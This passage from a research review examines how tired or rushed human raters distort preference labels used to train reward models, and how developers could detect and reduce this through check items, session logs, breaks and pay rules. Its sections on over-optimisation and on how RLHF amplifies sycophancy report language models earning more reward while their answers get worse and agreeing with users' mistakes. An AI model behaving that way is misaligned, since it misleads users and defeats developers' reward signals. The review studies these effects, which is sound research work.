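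Later work found a similar tolerance of random errors, but less of it on difficult questions. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with clean labels scored 84% on RewardBench, a benchmark with known better answers. Models trained with a quarter of the labels random scored 80%, and those with half random scored 76%. As the share of random labels rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat questions, but from 68% to 55% on difficult ones. Errors spread evenly across the data can therefore still do the most damage where good and bad answers are hardest to tell apart.

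The same experiments included a systematic error, a consistent shift in how raters used the grading scale. It did little harm. Scores stayed between 81% and 85%, probably because the shift usually left the better answer with the higher grade. A systematic error is dangerous when it favours one kind of answer over another.

Ferrara and colleagues tested that more dangerous kind of error. They had 60 simulated raters compare answers signed with first names, and gave most of them a bias towards certain names. The probability that the model signed with a name coded as a woman's rose from about half before training to 96% after DPO. The names were also coded as black or white. One of three groups of raters leaned the other way on this attribute, but the probability of the favoured kind of name still reached 99%.

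They also trained models on choices by 227 real people, who tended to prefer longer answers. The smaller model's answers grew by 96 tokens, from 289 to 385, and the larger model's by 68. This growth may not all be bias. The same people favoured formatted answers about as strongly as longer ones, but training hardly changed how often the models used formatting. Developers therefore can't predict how much a bias will change a model just from how strong it is in the labels.

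None of these experiments used tired or hurried raters. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) came closest in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They told crowdworkers to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison and gave each worker 50 comparisons, plus three quality checks. They then used the labels to train a 70-billion-parameter model. With a weak KL penalty, DPO improved the model quickly and then stopped helping, and with a strong one it improved the model slowly.

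The experiment had no group without a time limit, so it can't show how much harm the time limit did. The results looked most like those of a simulation with reliable comparison labels, and Ye and colleagues suggest that these everyday answers were fairly easy to compare even under time pressure. They might have found more harm if the answers had contained errors that took several minutes to check.

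### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

If a language model trains for long enough against a slightly wrong reward model, it can earn more reward while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) first measured how this develops, using a fixed reward model in place of human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* summarises the finding that the language model's true reward rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point.

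*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives a formula for the curve and finds that it also fits methods such as DPO:

R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the true reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model has moved), and α and β depend on the setup. True reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the model has lost everything it gained. The same study found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

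Less reliable labels can make this problem worse. When Ye and colleagues used perfect labels, a weak KL penalty gave the best results. When a small, error-prone model supplied the labels, only a strong penalty allowed any improvement, but it also kept the larger model from changing enough to correct its earlier mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally did not help against random errors. The results may differ because a small model's mistakes, unlike random errors, follow patterns that further training can exploit.

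Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if a reward model gives agreeable answers higher scores on average, light training on its scores makes the language model more agreeable. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

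The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers increased agreement with the mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and increased corrections on the rest. Optimisation can therefore help or harm, depending on which answers the reward model favours. It has less effect if the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer. The study doesn't show whether time pressure contributed to the bias.

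### When the test has the same errors

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If the same raters labelled the training and test comparisons under the same conditions, the test will count the model as accurate when it reproduces biases found in both sets.

Suppose that when the better answer is shorter, raters choose it only 38% of the time, as in the last row of the first table. On these pairs, a reward model that has learned the bias will prefer the longer, worse answer and agree with 62% of the test labels. A model that always identifies the better answer will agree with only 38%, so the developer will keep the biased one.

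Ferrara and colleagues measured a milder version of this with real raters. After DPO, the smaller model predicted new labels about 13 percentage points more accurately when the two answers differed substantially in length than when they didn't. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have counted the result as a success.

A reward model can also pass its test and fail later because the language model starts writing different kinds of answers. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports this with simulated agents. A reward model trained on labels with errors looked closer to the true reward than one trained on correct labels when tested on the behaviour used to train it, but further from the true reward on the behaviour that appeared once an agent trained against it. Adding more of the faulty labels seemed to make the problem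 worse.

### AI judges and later training

AI judges don't get tired, but they can pass on biases learned from tired or rushed raters. If rushed raters have trained a model to overvalue length, and that model then compares new answers, another model trained on its labels can learn the same preference. The second model's data would not show that the original raters were rushed.

Written instructions may not be enough to prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge compared answers using principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but a reward model trained on its choices still rewarded sycophancy. The study doesn't trace the bias to human raters.

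Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing this kind of inheritance in Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged many of the comparisons in the models' training data. They plan to compare versions from successive stages of training to see whether learning from these judgments changes the emotional style of the answers. GPT-4o also wrote some of the earlier training examples, so the models may already have had its style before they learned from its judgments.

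They also acknowledge an objection to their whole argument, that later training may dilute or override a bias from one group of raters. If a company collected a second dataset of the same size from rested raters with enough time, the share of affected labels in the earlier example would fall from 20% to 10%, and the shift from 3 points to 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the bias would multiply the odds by about 1.8 instead of 3.3. But if the second group worked to the same deadline, the extra data would preserve the shift.

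Training on answers that a program can check may weaken a bias in mathematics and coding, but it does less for questions like the one about the lease. It may also still depend on the earlier preference labels. In Tülu 3, this stage used no new preference labels, but one of its components started from a reward model trained on preferences. Automatic checks also need correct reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that even 20% to 30% wrong answers measurably reduced a model's accuracy, so errors in this stage may add to the problem it was meant to reduce.

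## How can fatigue and hurry be found in the data?

To find tired or hurried raters, a developer needs to log the conditions in which each rater worked and plant some comparisons among the ordinary ones. A developer can't find these raters from a reward model's test score if they also labelled the test set. The methods below are well known, but no published study appears to have combined them to measure how fatigue or hurry affects preference labels.

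### What the log has to contain

| What to record for each comparison | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|
| A code for the rater | Whether people got worse late in the day or less careful people were working then |
| The rater's local time | Whether the label comes from the afternoon or the middle of the night |
| Position in the session, and gaps between comparisons | How long the rater had worked since the last break |
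| The screen side of each answer | Whether the rater favours one side |
| The length of each answer as displayed | Whether the pull of longer answers grows during a session |
| Time spent, the time limit and the pay rule | Whether the rater hurried, and what might have caused it |
| Skipped and expired comparisons | Whether the longest comparisons are missing from the data |
| The version of the instructions | Whether a change in the labels began with a change in the rules |

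Public datasets usually lack most of the information needed to detect fatigue or hurry, and some don't even identify the rater. An analyst who has only the texts and the winner of each comparison can count how often the longer answer wins. But a rate of 60% could mean that raters lean slightly towards longer answers all day, or that they judge carefully in the morning and choose by length in the afternoon.

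Rater codes and timestamps allow a rough reconstruction of raters' work sessions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating session length from the gaps between judgments, and checking whether sudden shifts in the data coincide with new guidelines, a new model or a change in a vendor's policy. However, a 40-minute gap may be a lunch break, an unpaid wait for the next task, or work for another company.

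### Repeat items and swapped positions

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first choice. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random. But with 20 repeats, the margin of error on how often a rater makes the same choice again is about 18 percentage points, so a decline of a few points over a session would be visible only across many raters.

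Even attentive raters don't always agree with themselves. If a rater chooses answer A with probability p, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². The attentive rater in the first section chose the better answer 88% of the time, so they would make the same choice twice 79% of the time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If all the comparisons had been equally hard, 68% would correspond to people choosing their usual favourite 80% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 77%. The study did not compare tired people with rested ones, so it provides only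 a baseline for repeat items.

Swapping the two answers' positions when a pair is shown again adds information without requiring more ratings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this in a study where eight people rated how similar two answers were. Each person saw three pairs again with the sides reversed, at least 12 items later.

The table applies the rater formula, with k = 2 and Δr = 1, to the lease comparison, where the shorter answer is better. The first two columns show the chance that a rater chooses the same answer twice, and the last two show the chance that they choose correctly on a check item.

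| Rater | Same choice, positions unchanged | Same choice, positions swapped | Easy check item (Δr = 4), equal lengths | Hard check item (Δr = 1), shorter answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 79% | 79% | over 99% | 88% |
| Lapse rate of 0.2 | 69% | 69% | 90% | 80% |
| Sensitivity halved | 61% | 61% | 98% | 73% |
| Strong side bias (b = 3 towards one side) | 80% | 27% | over 99% | 63% |
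| Strong pull of 4 towards the longer answer | 79% | 79% | over 99% | 12% |

Repeating a comparison in the same order can reveal lapses and lost sensitivity, but it can't separate the two. It also misses side bias, because a rater who strongly favors one side looks as consistent as an attentive rater until the responses swap positions. Neither same-order nor swapped repeats reveal a rater who chooses by length.

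*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to test a rater's consistency without repeating any comparisons. The test has the rater compare three answers in pairs and looks for circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But only two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a rater who clicks at random passes three times out of four, and one who always chooses the longer answer never fails. Sincere choices can also be circular, for example when a rater judges one pair by grammar and another by fluency.

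### Check items

A developer could look for fatigue by planting serious errors in chatbot answers and comparing the share that raters catch early and late in a session. Airport security services use a similar method to measure how often screeners miss weapons. Real weapons turn up too rarely to measure this well, so software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and records which ones the screener reports. The errors planted for raters would also have to be rare, because people in vigilance experiments adjust to how often signals appear. Raters who met planted errors every few minutes would probably search harder than usual, and the developer would overestimate how many real errors they catch.

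Easy check items mainly detect lapses, so a developer also needs hard ones, including pairs in which a shortcut cue favours the worse answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a similar approach to test whether similar form made people rate answers as more alike. It took three pairs of answers with quite different content and gave both answers in each pair the same kinds of headings, bullet points and stock phrases. For preference labels, the shorter answer should be right in half of the hard check items and the longer one in the other half.

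The same study showed each person two pairs with identical text on both sides, as an attention check. When raters must choose a preferred side, neither side of such a pair is right, so their choices directly measure side bias. Without lapses, the share of left-hand choices is σ(b), where b is the bias towards the left.

### Response times and long runs

A minimum response time removes labels that came too quickly for anyone to have read the answers. Ten seconds, for example, is too short to read two 400-word answers. This filter catches some lapses and some cases where skimming made raters less sensitive to differences between the answers. It misses raters who leave the page open while doing something else, and it doesn't detect side bias or shortcuts in labels that meet the minimum.

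A stricter floor would also remove good labels. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each. The fastest student's median time was 108 seconds per pair. Finishing both stories in that time means reading about 550 words a minute, with no time left for the six judgments each pair required. The researchers kept this student's labels because the student was a trained reader who worked at a steady pace, and because leaving the labels out moved the results by less than two percentage points. The second reason is weak, since removing one of seven raters would change the average only slightly even if that rater had clicked at random.

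A steady pace doesn't rule out fatigue either. The researchers logged times partly to watch for fatigue and found a stable pace throughout, but three of the seven students said afterwards that they had been fatigued. One said fatigue would have changed their answers, and two said "maybe".

Slow raters aren't always careful. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315), perhaps because they found the choice difficult. Mouse tracking shows more directly than a timer whether someone has read the text, and the researchers used it to drop the 1.9% of comparisons in which a person had viewed less than a tenth of the words.

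A long run of choices on the same side can be a sign of lapses or side bias, but chance also produces runs. If the responses are randomly assigned to sides, about one attentive rater in four will choose the same side ten times in a row at some point in 300 comparisons.

### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues counted a conflict when one person's scores for two similar items were at least 15 points apart. They found conflicts in the 19.9% of PRISM pairs mentioned earlier and in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) from PluriHarms, the dataset of harm scores. Neither analysis used choices between two answers.

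Both rates depend heavily on which pairs are counted. The PluriHarms scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference in scores was correct. On the other three, which asked for the same thing in different words, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. For PRISM, an appendix gives a conflict rate of 55% in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. It doesn't explain the gap, but the larger pool may match prompts without matching answers, and different answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores.

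The strictest comparison covers 44 cases in which one person gave conflicting scores to exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. After reading the cases, the researchers concluded that in 25 the person had no real opinion, because the exchange was a greeting or a plain fact. In 14 the person had probably weighed different considerations each time, in four the person seemed confused or hadn't read the answer, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

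Removing the less consistent half of annotators changed the majority harm verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. The study repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, took the majority verdict, and compared the results with draws from all annotators. When it drew only from the less consistent half, the verdict changed on 11 prompts. The claim that removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of verdicts seems to combine the two counts. The study doesn't report how many verdicts would have changed with a randomly chosen half.

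This analysis also used a different measure of inconsistency. It compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme could therefore count as inconsistent.

None of this shows that fatigue caused the conflicts, because the researchers did not compare scores from early and late in a session or from tired and rested people. A tired person who clicked at random on a greeting would be counted in the "no real opinion" group with everyone else. Conflicts persisted among people who passed attention checks, which the researchers take as evidence against simple inattention. This doesn't rule out fatigue, because a rater whose sensitivity has halved still gets 98% of easy check items right.

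### Following each rater through a session

With rater codes and positions, an analyst can test whether people get worse as a session goes on. For comparison j by rater i, a simple model is

log-odds of agreement = α_i + β · position_ij + controls

Agreement can mean matching the right answer on a check item or matching the majority of other raters. α_i is rater i's usual level of agreement, so a change in who is working doesn't by itself affect β. A negative β means raters agree less as the session continues, possibly because of more lapses, lower sensitivity or a growing side bias. The controls include answer length, topic and the version of the instructions.

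This method misses biases that raters share. If everyone starts choosing the longer answer in the third hour, agreement between raters may even rise. An analyst can look for shared biases by modeling which answer raters choose and testing whether the influence of length or screen side grows over the session.

Several things other than fatigue can also produce a trend, or hide one:

- **Practice.** *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that people get faster over roughly the first 25 tweets they label. If they also get more accurate, practice could cancel out a real decline.
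- **Tired people leaving.** If half the raters would drop from 88% to 78% correct in the third hour but log off before it starts, the log will show a steady 88%.
- **Harder work arriving later.** Raters may put off long comparisons until the end of a session.
- **Changed instructions or screens.** In the hate-speech study cited in *Annotation Sensitivity*, layout mattered as well as question order. With both questions on one screen, annotators labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech, which lies between the rates for the two orders.

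Changes between days can also look like a decline within a session. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. One of them labelled two batches on different days. That annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026. A straight line fitted across both batches would make this jump look like gradual drift.

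*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes a longer project that had several of these problems at once. Three students labelled tweets in Setswana, and their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of them also gave longer runs of identical labels, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. But some of the later batches coincided with tests and end-of-semester work, and the time between different students labelling the same tweet grew, averaging more than 20 days in the last batch. Speed did not explain the fall, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had levelled off.

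### A randomised test

A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random when raters see each comparison and how long they have. The test could work like this:

1. Experts with plenty of time label a set of comparisons in advance, including some with hidden errors.
2. Raters who already know the guidelines each work a full session. A random draw decides which comparisons a rater sees in the first half hour and which after three hours.
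3. A second draw gives each comparison a short or a long time limit, for example two minutes or ten.
4. The instructions stay the same throughout, and the raters' pay does not depend on speed. The developer records everyone who leaves early and when.

Because each comparison appears in all four conditions for different raters, its difficulty can't explain a difference between the conditions. Giving each rater a random order, as *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* did with its texts, also keeps the influence of the preceding item from building up at one position. Practice remains a problem, because raters have always had more of it by the time they reach the late comparisons. To separate practice from fatigue, the developer can give a random half of the raters a long break just before the late comparisons. These raters will have had as much practice as the others but more rest.

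The number of comparisons needed in each group follows from a standard formula. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates of agreement with the experts' labels. A starting level of 75% is realistic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared 5,651 pairs of research reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time.

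| Agreement falls from 75% to | Independent comparisons needed per group |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 1,250 |
| 72% | about 3,400 |
| 73% | about 7,500 |
| 74% | about 29,800 |

The loss suggested earlier for a rested rater who sets their own pace was at most about two points, so a developer would need at least 7,500 comparisons in each group to detect it. Small studies can't reliably detect a loss that small. The researchers who compared stories calculated that with 20 pairs judged by seven people, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more.

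Errors in the experts' labels make a drop in the raters' accuracy even harder to detect. If those labels are right 90% of the time, a three-point fall in agreement means the raters' accuracy fell by nearly four points.

The table's figures apply only if every label is independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be similar. With 50 comparisons per rater and a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between labels from the same rater, the design effect is 3.45, so detecting the fall to 72% would take about 11,700 labels per group from about 234 raters. Having every rater work in both conditions lowers this number because it cancels out steady differences between raters, though not differences in how quickly they tire. Testing whether a short time limit harms tired raters' labels more than fresh raters' labels takes about four times as many labels as testing either factor alone, for an effect of the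 same size.

Measuring how often raters catch hidden errors may work better than measuring overall agreement. If the share of serious errors that raters catch fell from 84% to 69%, as in the earlier illustration, about 120 comparisons with such an error in each group would be enough to detect the drop, before allowing for clustering.

### How monitoring can change the work

Raters who know that someone is timing and testing them may work differently. If fast answers trigger a warning, a rater can leave the page open until the minimum time has passed, so the recorded time no longer measures reading. If raters can lose their jobs for failing check items, they may focus on spotting which items are checks. Others may quit, as many did in Hata and colleagues' experiment, which would look like rising quality in the log.

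Monitoring may also add to the time pressure a developer wants to detect. No published study appears to have measured this effect on preference labels. An experiment could instead understate the effects of fatigue, because volunteers who know the study is about fatigue may try harder in the fourth hour than they would on an ordinary evening.

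## How can the work be arranged to reduce fatigue and hurry?

Closer monitoring can add to the pressure on raters, so a developer has good reason to change the work itself. The developer could, for example, lengthen breaks, shorten sessions, change the pay or assign fewer comparisons. Researchers have tested two such changes on people who rate or score things: short diversions for crowd workers who rated Wikipedia articles, and shorter sessions for the scorers of spoken English described earlier. Much of the other evidence comes from airports and laboratories.

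### Breaks and feedback

In Norman Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break restored people's ability to detect signals. Klein and Feltmate add that feedback on performance also reduced the decline in detection, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They also describe a later experiment in which people watched a similar clock and pressed buttons when lights flashed. Performance on both tasks declined much less among those who stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes than among those who worked straight through.

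Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019) report in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* that people who received feedback in training also did better in a later test without it. A developer can give raters reliable feedback only on check items, because ordinary comparisons have no known answer. Showing raters the right answer and the reason for it straight away would probably help more than warning them about accuracy. Such a warning resembles the urging that failed in Mackworth's test, and it may also make raters fear for their jobs.

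Short breaks make people feel better, but their effect on performance is less certain. Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, combined 22 samples that compared people who took a break of ten minutes or less with a control group, 2,335 people in all. Breaks reduced reported fatigue (standardised effect 0.35). The average effect on performance was 0.16, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.37, so it could be zero. It also depended on the work:

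| Work before the break | Samples | Effect of the break on performance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 2 | 0.56 (0.01 to 1.12) |
| Creative | 3 | 0.38 (0.11 to 0.64) |
| Demanding mental tasks | 9 | −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.20) |

Comparing two long answers is most like the work in the last row, which is discouraging. But in three of the experiments with demanding tasks, the break lasted ten seconds or less. Across all the studies, longer breaks were associated with larger gains, though the studies with longer breaks may have differed in other ways. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from demanding tasks. They couldn't test this because they excluded breaks longer than that.

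*An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, written about doctors who discuss cancer cases in long meetings, has more encouraging findings. It reports that breaks of five to ten minutes with food, light exercise or mindfulness improved speed and accuracy. However, some of its field evidence comes from judges, whose rulings have no known right answer.

The benefit of a break may also be brief. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work, but cites two studies in which attention improved for only the first half hour after a break. If the same is true of raters, a lunch break will do little to improve comparisons made at 4 pm.

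Taking a break seems to matter more than how people spend it. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, rest and exercise restored vigilance about equally. But Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, argue that waiting doesn't count as rest if people have to stay alert for something. Raters who sit at their screens in case a task appears are therefore not taking a break, even though the log shows a gap. Schumann and colleagues also warn that after a very long break, people need time to get back into the task. They conclude that research can't yet answer fundamental questions about rest, and *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* also treats how best to structure breaks as an open question.

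### Games and comics for crowd workers

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested breaks on Mechanical Turk, with 30 workers in each of nine groups. Each worker rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether two database entries described the same thing, or identified the subjects of images. Workers had at least an hour of work available and could leave at any time. Some groups occasionally got a comic to read, others got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds, and the rest had no breaks. The researchers adjusted pay so that breaks didn't change what workers earned.

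The main measure was how long workers stayed. If the published coefficients refer to the number of tasks completed, as they appear to, they imply these ratios:

| Task | Work done with the game, compared with no break | Work done with the comic, compared with no break |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times | 4.6 times |
| Matching database entries | 1.3 times (not significant) | 2.8 times |
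| Identifying images | 0.5 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |

Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. Rzeszotarski and colleagues think the game interrupted the quick rhythm of the image task and differed too much from the matching task. The exact ratios are unreliable because each group had only 30 workers.

The team followed this with a larger paper, *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015). A reader's notes on it, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, describe a dice game and a story told in instalments, offered about every ten minutes as diversions that workers could skip. Both kept about 20% more workers on the Wikipedia task, and neither affected accuracy.

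Rating an article's quality is fairly similar to rating a chatbot's answer, so these trials are useful. But they are better evidence about boredom than about fatigue, and keeping raters longer isn't always good for the labels. If someone works for three hours instead of one because of a comic, they have two more hours in which to get tired. A developer who wants better labels would have to combine such diversions with a limit on session length.

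### Limits on session length

Airport security already limits how long people screen images without a break. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who examine X-ray images of cabin baggage should normally stop after 20 minutes and not view images again for at least 10 minutes. The limit seems to come from general research on vigilance rather than studies of baggage screening.

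Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested a 20-minute limit on screening in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* and found little need for one so short. Screeners worked for an hour in a simulation, either with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes or without a break. Detection performance didn't fall in either group, although those who took breaks reported less distress.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at an international airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to the usual 20-minute sessions or to sessions of up to an hour, and analysed the 41 people who had completed enough sessions. In the longer sessions, screeners caught a stable share of planted threats when bags came at a low or average rate. When bags came quickly, they sped up and caught fewer as the session went on. The researchers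 suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

The trial may understate the decline. Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results for the last 20 minutes come mainly from people who felt able to continue. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe found a larger drop when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. They caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace, their detection rate was stable.

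None of these limits transfers directly, because a chatbot comparison takes minutes rather than seconds. The pattern still suggests that a session cap matters most for raters who can't slow down. TOEFL scorers were more accurate on shorter shifts or sessions, which is better evidence that a cap could help raters, but it doesn't show how long the cap should be.

A cap on one platform also doesn't limit how many hours a rater works in a day. More than half of the respondents to the union survey had another job, and a rater whose session ends after two hours may log on elsewhere, especially if the cap reduces their income.

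### Mixed tasks, upsetting material and chosen hours

Whether raters need a rest or a change of task depends on why their attention declines. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* notes that people need rest when their attention is depleted and a more engaging task when the work is monotonous. A developer who isn't sure of the cause could offer both, for example by moving raters from long factual comparisons to short questions about tone after half an hour, with a few minutes' rest in between.

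The matching task on Mechanical Turk suggests that switching has a drawback. A rater who changes projects also has to recall a different set of guidelines. Changing every half hour, rather than after every comparison, would require this only once per block.

Limits on upsetting material are mainly for the raters' welfare, but they may also protect the labels if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that distress changes what raters prefer. A developer could cap the number of upsetting comparisons per session and place neutral ones after them. Letting raters opt out is kinder than making them continue, but it changes who supplies the labels. If the people most disturbed by messages about self-harm leave, the remaining raters may judge the answers differently than the full group would, even when nobody is distressed. A low cap for everyone would change the group less. Neither rule works if raters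 lose pay because of it.

Raters who choose their own hours and breaks can avoid working when they are sleepy and rest when they need to. In an experiment by Buser and colleagues (2023), beginners examined baggage images for an hour, and those who took breaks when they liked performed as well as those with fixed breaks of five or ten minutes after every 20 minutes. This is a reason to trust people to decide when to rest, at least over an hour. The mammogram readers also chose their own pace and breaks, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that they may have been motivated by wanting to reduce illness. A rater paid to compare greetings may not have that motivation.

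Raters who are free to set their own hours still have little choice when work appears at 7 pm and may be gone by morning. A company could announce the amount of work in advance and reserve a share for each rater, so that raters could sleep without losing a week's income.

### What random order can and can't do

Presenting prompts in random order keeps fatigue from affecting mainly one kind of prompt. Suppose raters lapse on 5% of comparisons in the first half of a session and 15% in the second, and the better answer is always better by 2 points. If travel questions always come first and medical ones last, the reward model will learn a difference of 1.83 points for travel and 1.54 for medicine. In random order, it will learn a difference of about 1.68 for both.

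The raters are as tired as before and still lapse on 10% of comparisons overall, but their errors now shrink both differences equally. A developer can partly correct equal shrinkage with a weaker KL penalty, and it is less likely to put a polite wrong answer above a curt correct one.

A developer who groups tasks into half-hour blocks can randomise the order of the blocks instead. Two raters could also receive the same comparisons in opposite orders, so that no comparison is judged only by raters at the end of a session. However, this made no difference in the breast-screening trial.

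Random order does nothing about a time limit. A five-minute limit will still cut short the longest comparisons wherever they come in the session.

### The best pace

Hurrying raters might seem worthwhile if it produces many more labels. The drift-diffusion model makes it possible to calculate when this is true. Suppose again that the drift μ, the average evidence for the better answer per unit of time, is 0.5. The usual measure of what a label is worth is Fisher information, which expresses how much one observation narrows the uncertainty about an unknown number, in this case μ. Twice the information means that half as many labels give the same precision. For one choice,

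information = 4a² · P(1 − P)

where a is the threshold and P is the chance of choosing the better answer. Dividing by the average time per comparison gives the information per unit of time.

| Threshold (a) | Better answer chosen | Information per choice | Per unit of time, deciding only | Per unit of time, with 5 units of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.68 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
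| 3 | 95% | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

If only deciding took time, as is roughly the case when someone compares one-second video clips, quick choices (threshold a = 1) would yield more than careful ones (a = 2), at 0.85 against 0.55. But if each comparison also requires 5 units of reading time, careful choices yield more, at 0.21 against 0.13, because a hasty decision wastes the time already spent reading. The best threshold is then about 1.9, at which a rater is right 87% of the time.

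Careful choices yield more information per hour than quick ones once reading takes more than about 0.94 units, which is less than a third of the time a careful rater spends deciding. In the earlier example of 200 seconds of reading and 20 of deciding, they yield twice as much.

Extreme care isn't worthwhile either. When nearly every choice favors the same answer, the labels show which answer is better but little about how much better it is.

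The calculation makes hurry look better than it is because it ignores bias. Lowering the threshold strengthens any bias a rater starts with, and collecting more labels won't correct that. The calculation also assumes that hurried raters read everything, but many will save time by skipping the paragraph that contains the mistake.

### Pay and time limits

If reading takes 5 units of time, a rater spends 8.05 units per comparison at a threshold of 2 and 5.92 at a threshold of 1. A rater paid a fixed price per label can therefore earn 36% more per hour by hurrying, but the developer then gets less than half as much information from each label for the same price.

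Hourly pay removes this incentive if it covers all the hours a person works. The Telus worker's hourly rate did not, because a ten-minute task earned only five minutes' pay. Paid breaks matter too, because raters who lose money by resting will tend not to rest. Paying for waiting time would also make it easier for raters to leave the screen between tasks, if the company guaranteed that the next task would still be there.

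Under hourly pay, a rater earns as much for working slowly as for working well, so companies may bring back timers. Checking a rater's average pace over a week, together with their results on check items, would be less harmful because taking a long time on one difficult item wouldn't count against them.

If a company does want a time limit for each task, it could base the limit on the length of the text. Under a flat limit of five minutes, a rater who reads 240 words a minute has 1 minute 40 seconds left for checking after reading 800 words, and no time left after 1,200. A limit equal to the reading time plus five minutes would leave five minutes for checking in both cases. Raters would still need a way to ask for more time, because a short answer can contain a claim that takes 20 minutes to verify.

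Fisher information can also help estimate whether breaks are worth the rating time they take up. A paid ten-minute break after every two hours of work takes up about 8% of paid time. For a comparison that an attentive rater gets right 88% of the time, a rise in lapses from 5% to 7% removes about 8% of the information in the label. A break that prevented this rise for the next two hours would therefore roughly make up for the lost rating time, but one that worked for only half an hour would not. This estimate counts only random errors. If rest also helped raters notice dangerous advice, it could be worth much more than the time it took.

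### Giving some comparisons to AI judges

AI judges don't tire, and they can take over part of the work. A rater who spends three minutes on each comparison completes 160 in eight hours. If an AI judge handled half of them, the rater could spend six minutes on each of the other 80 for the same wages.

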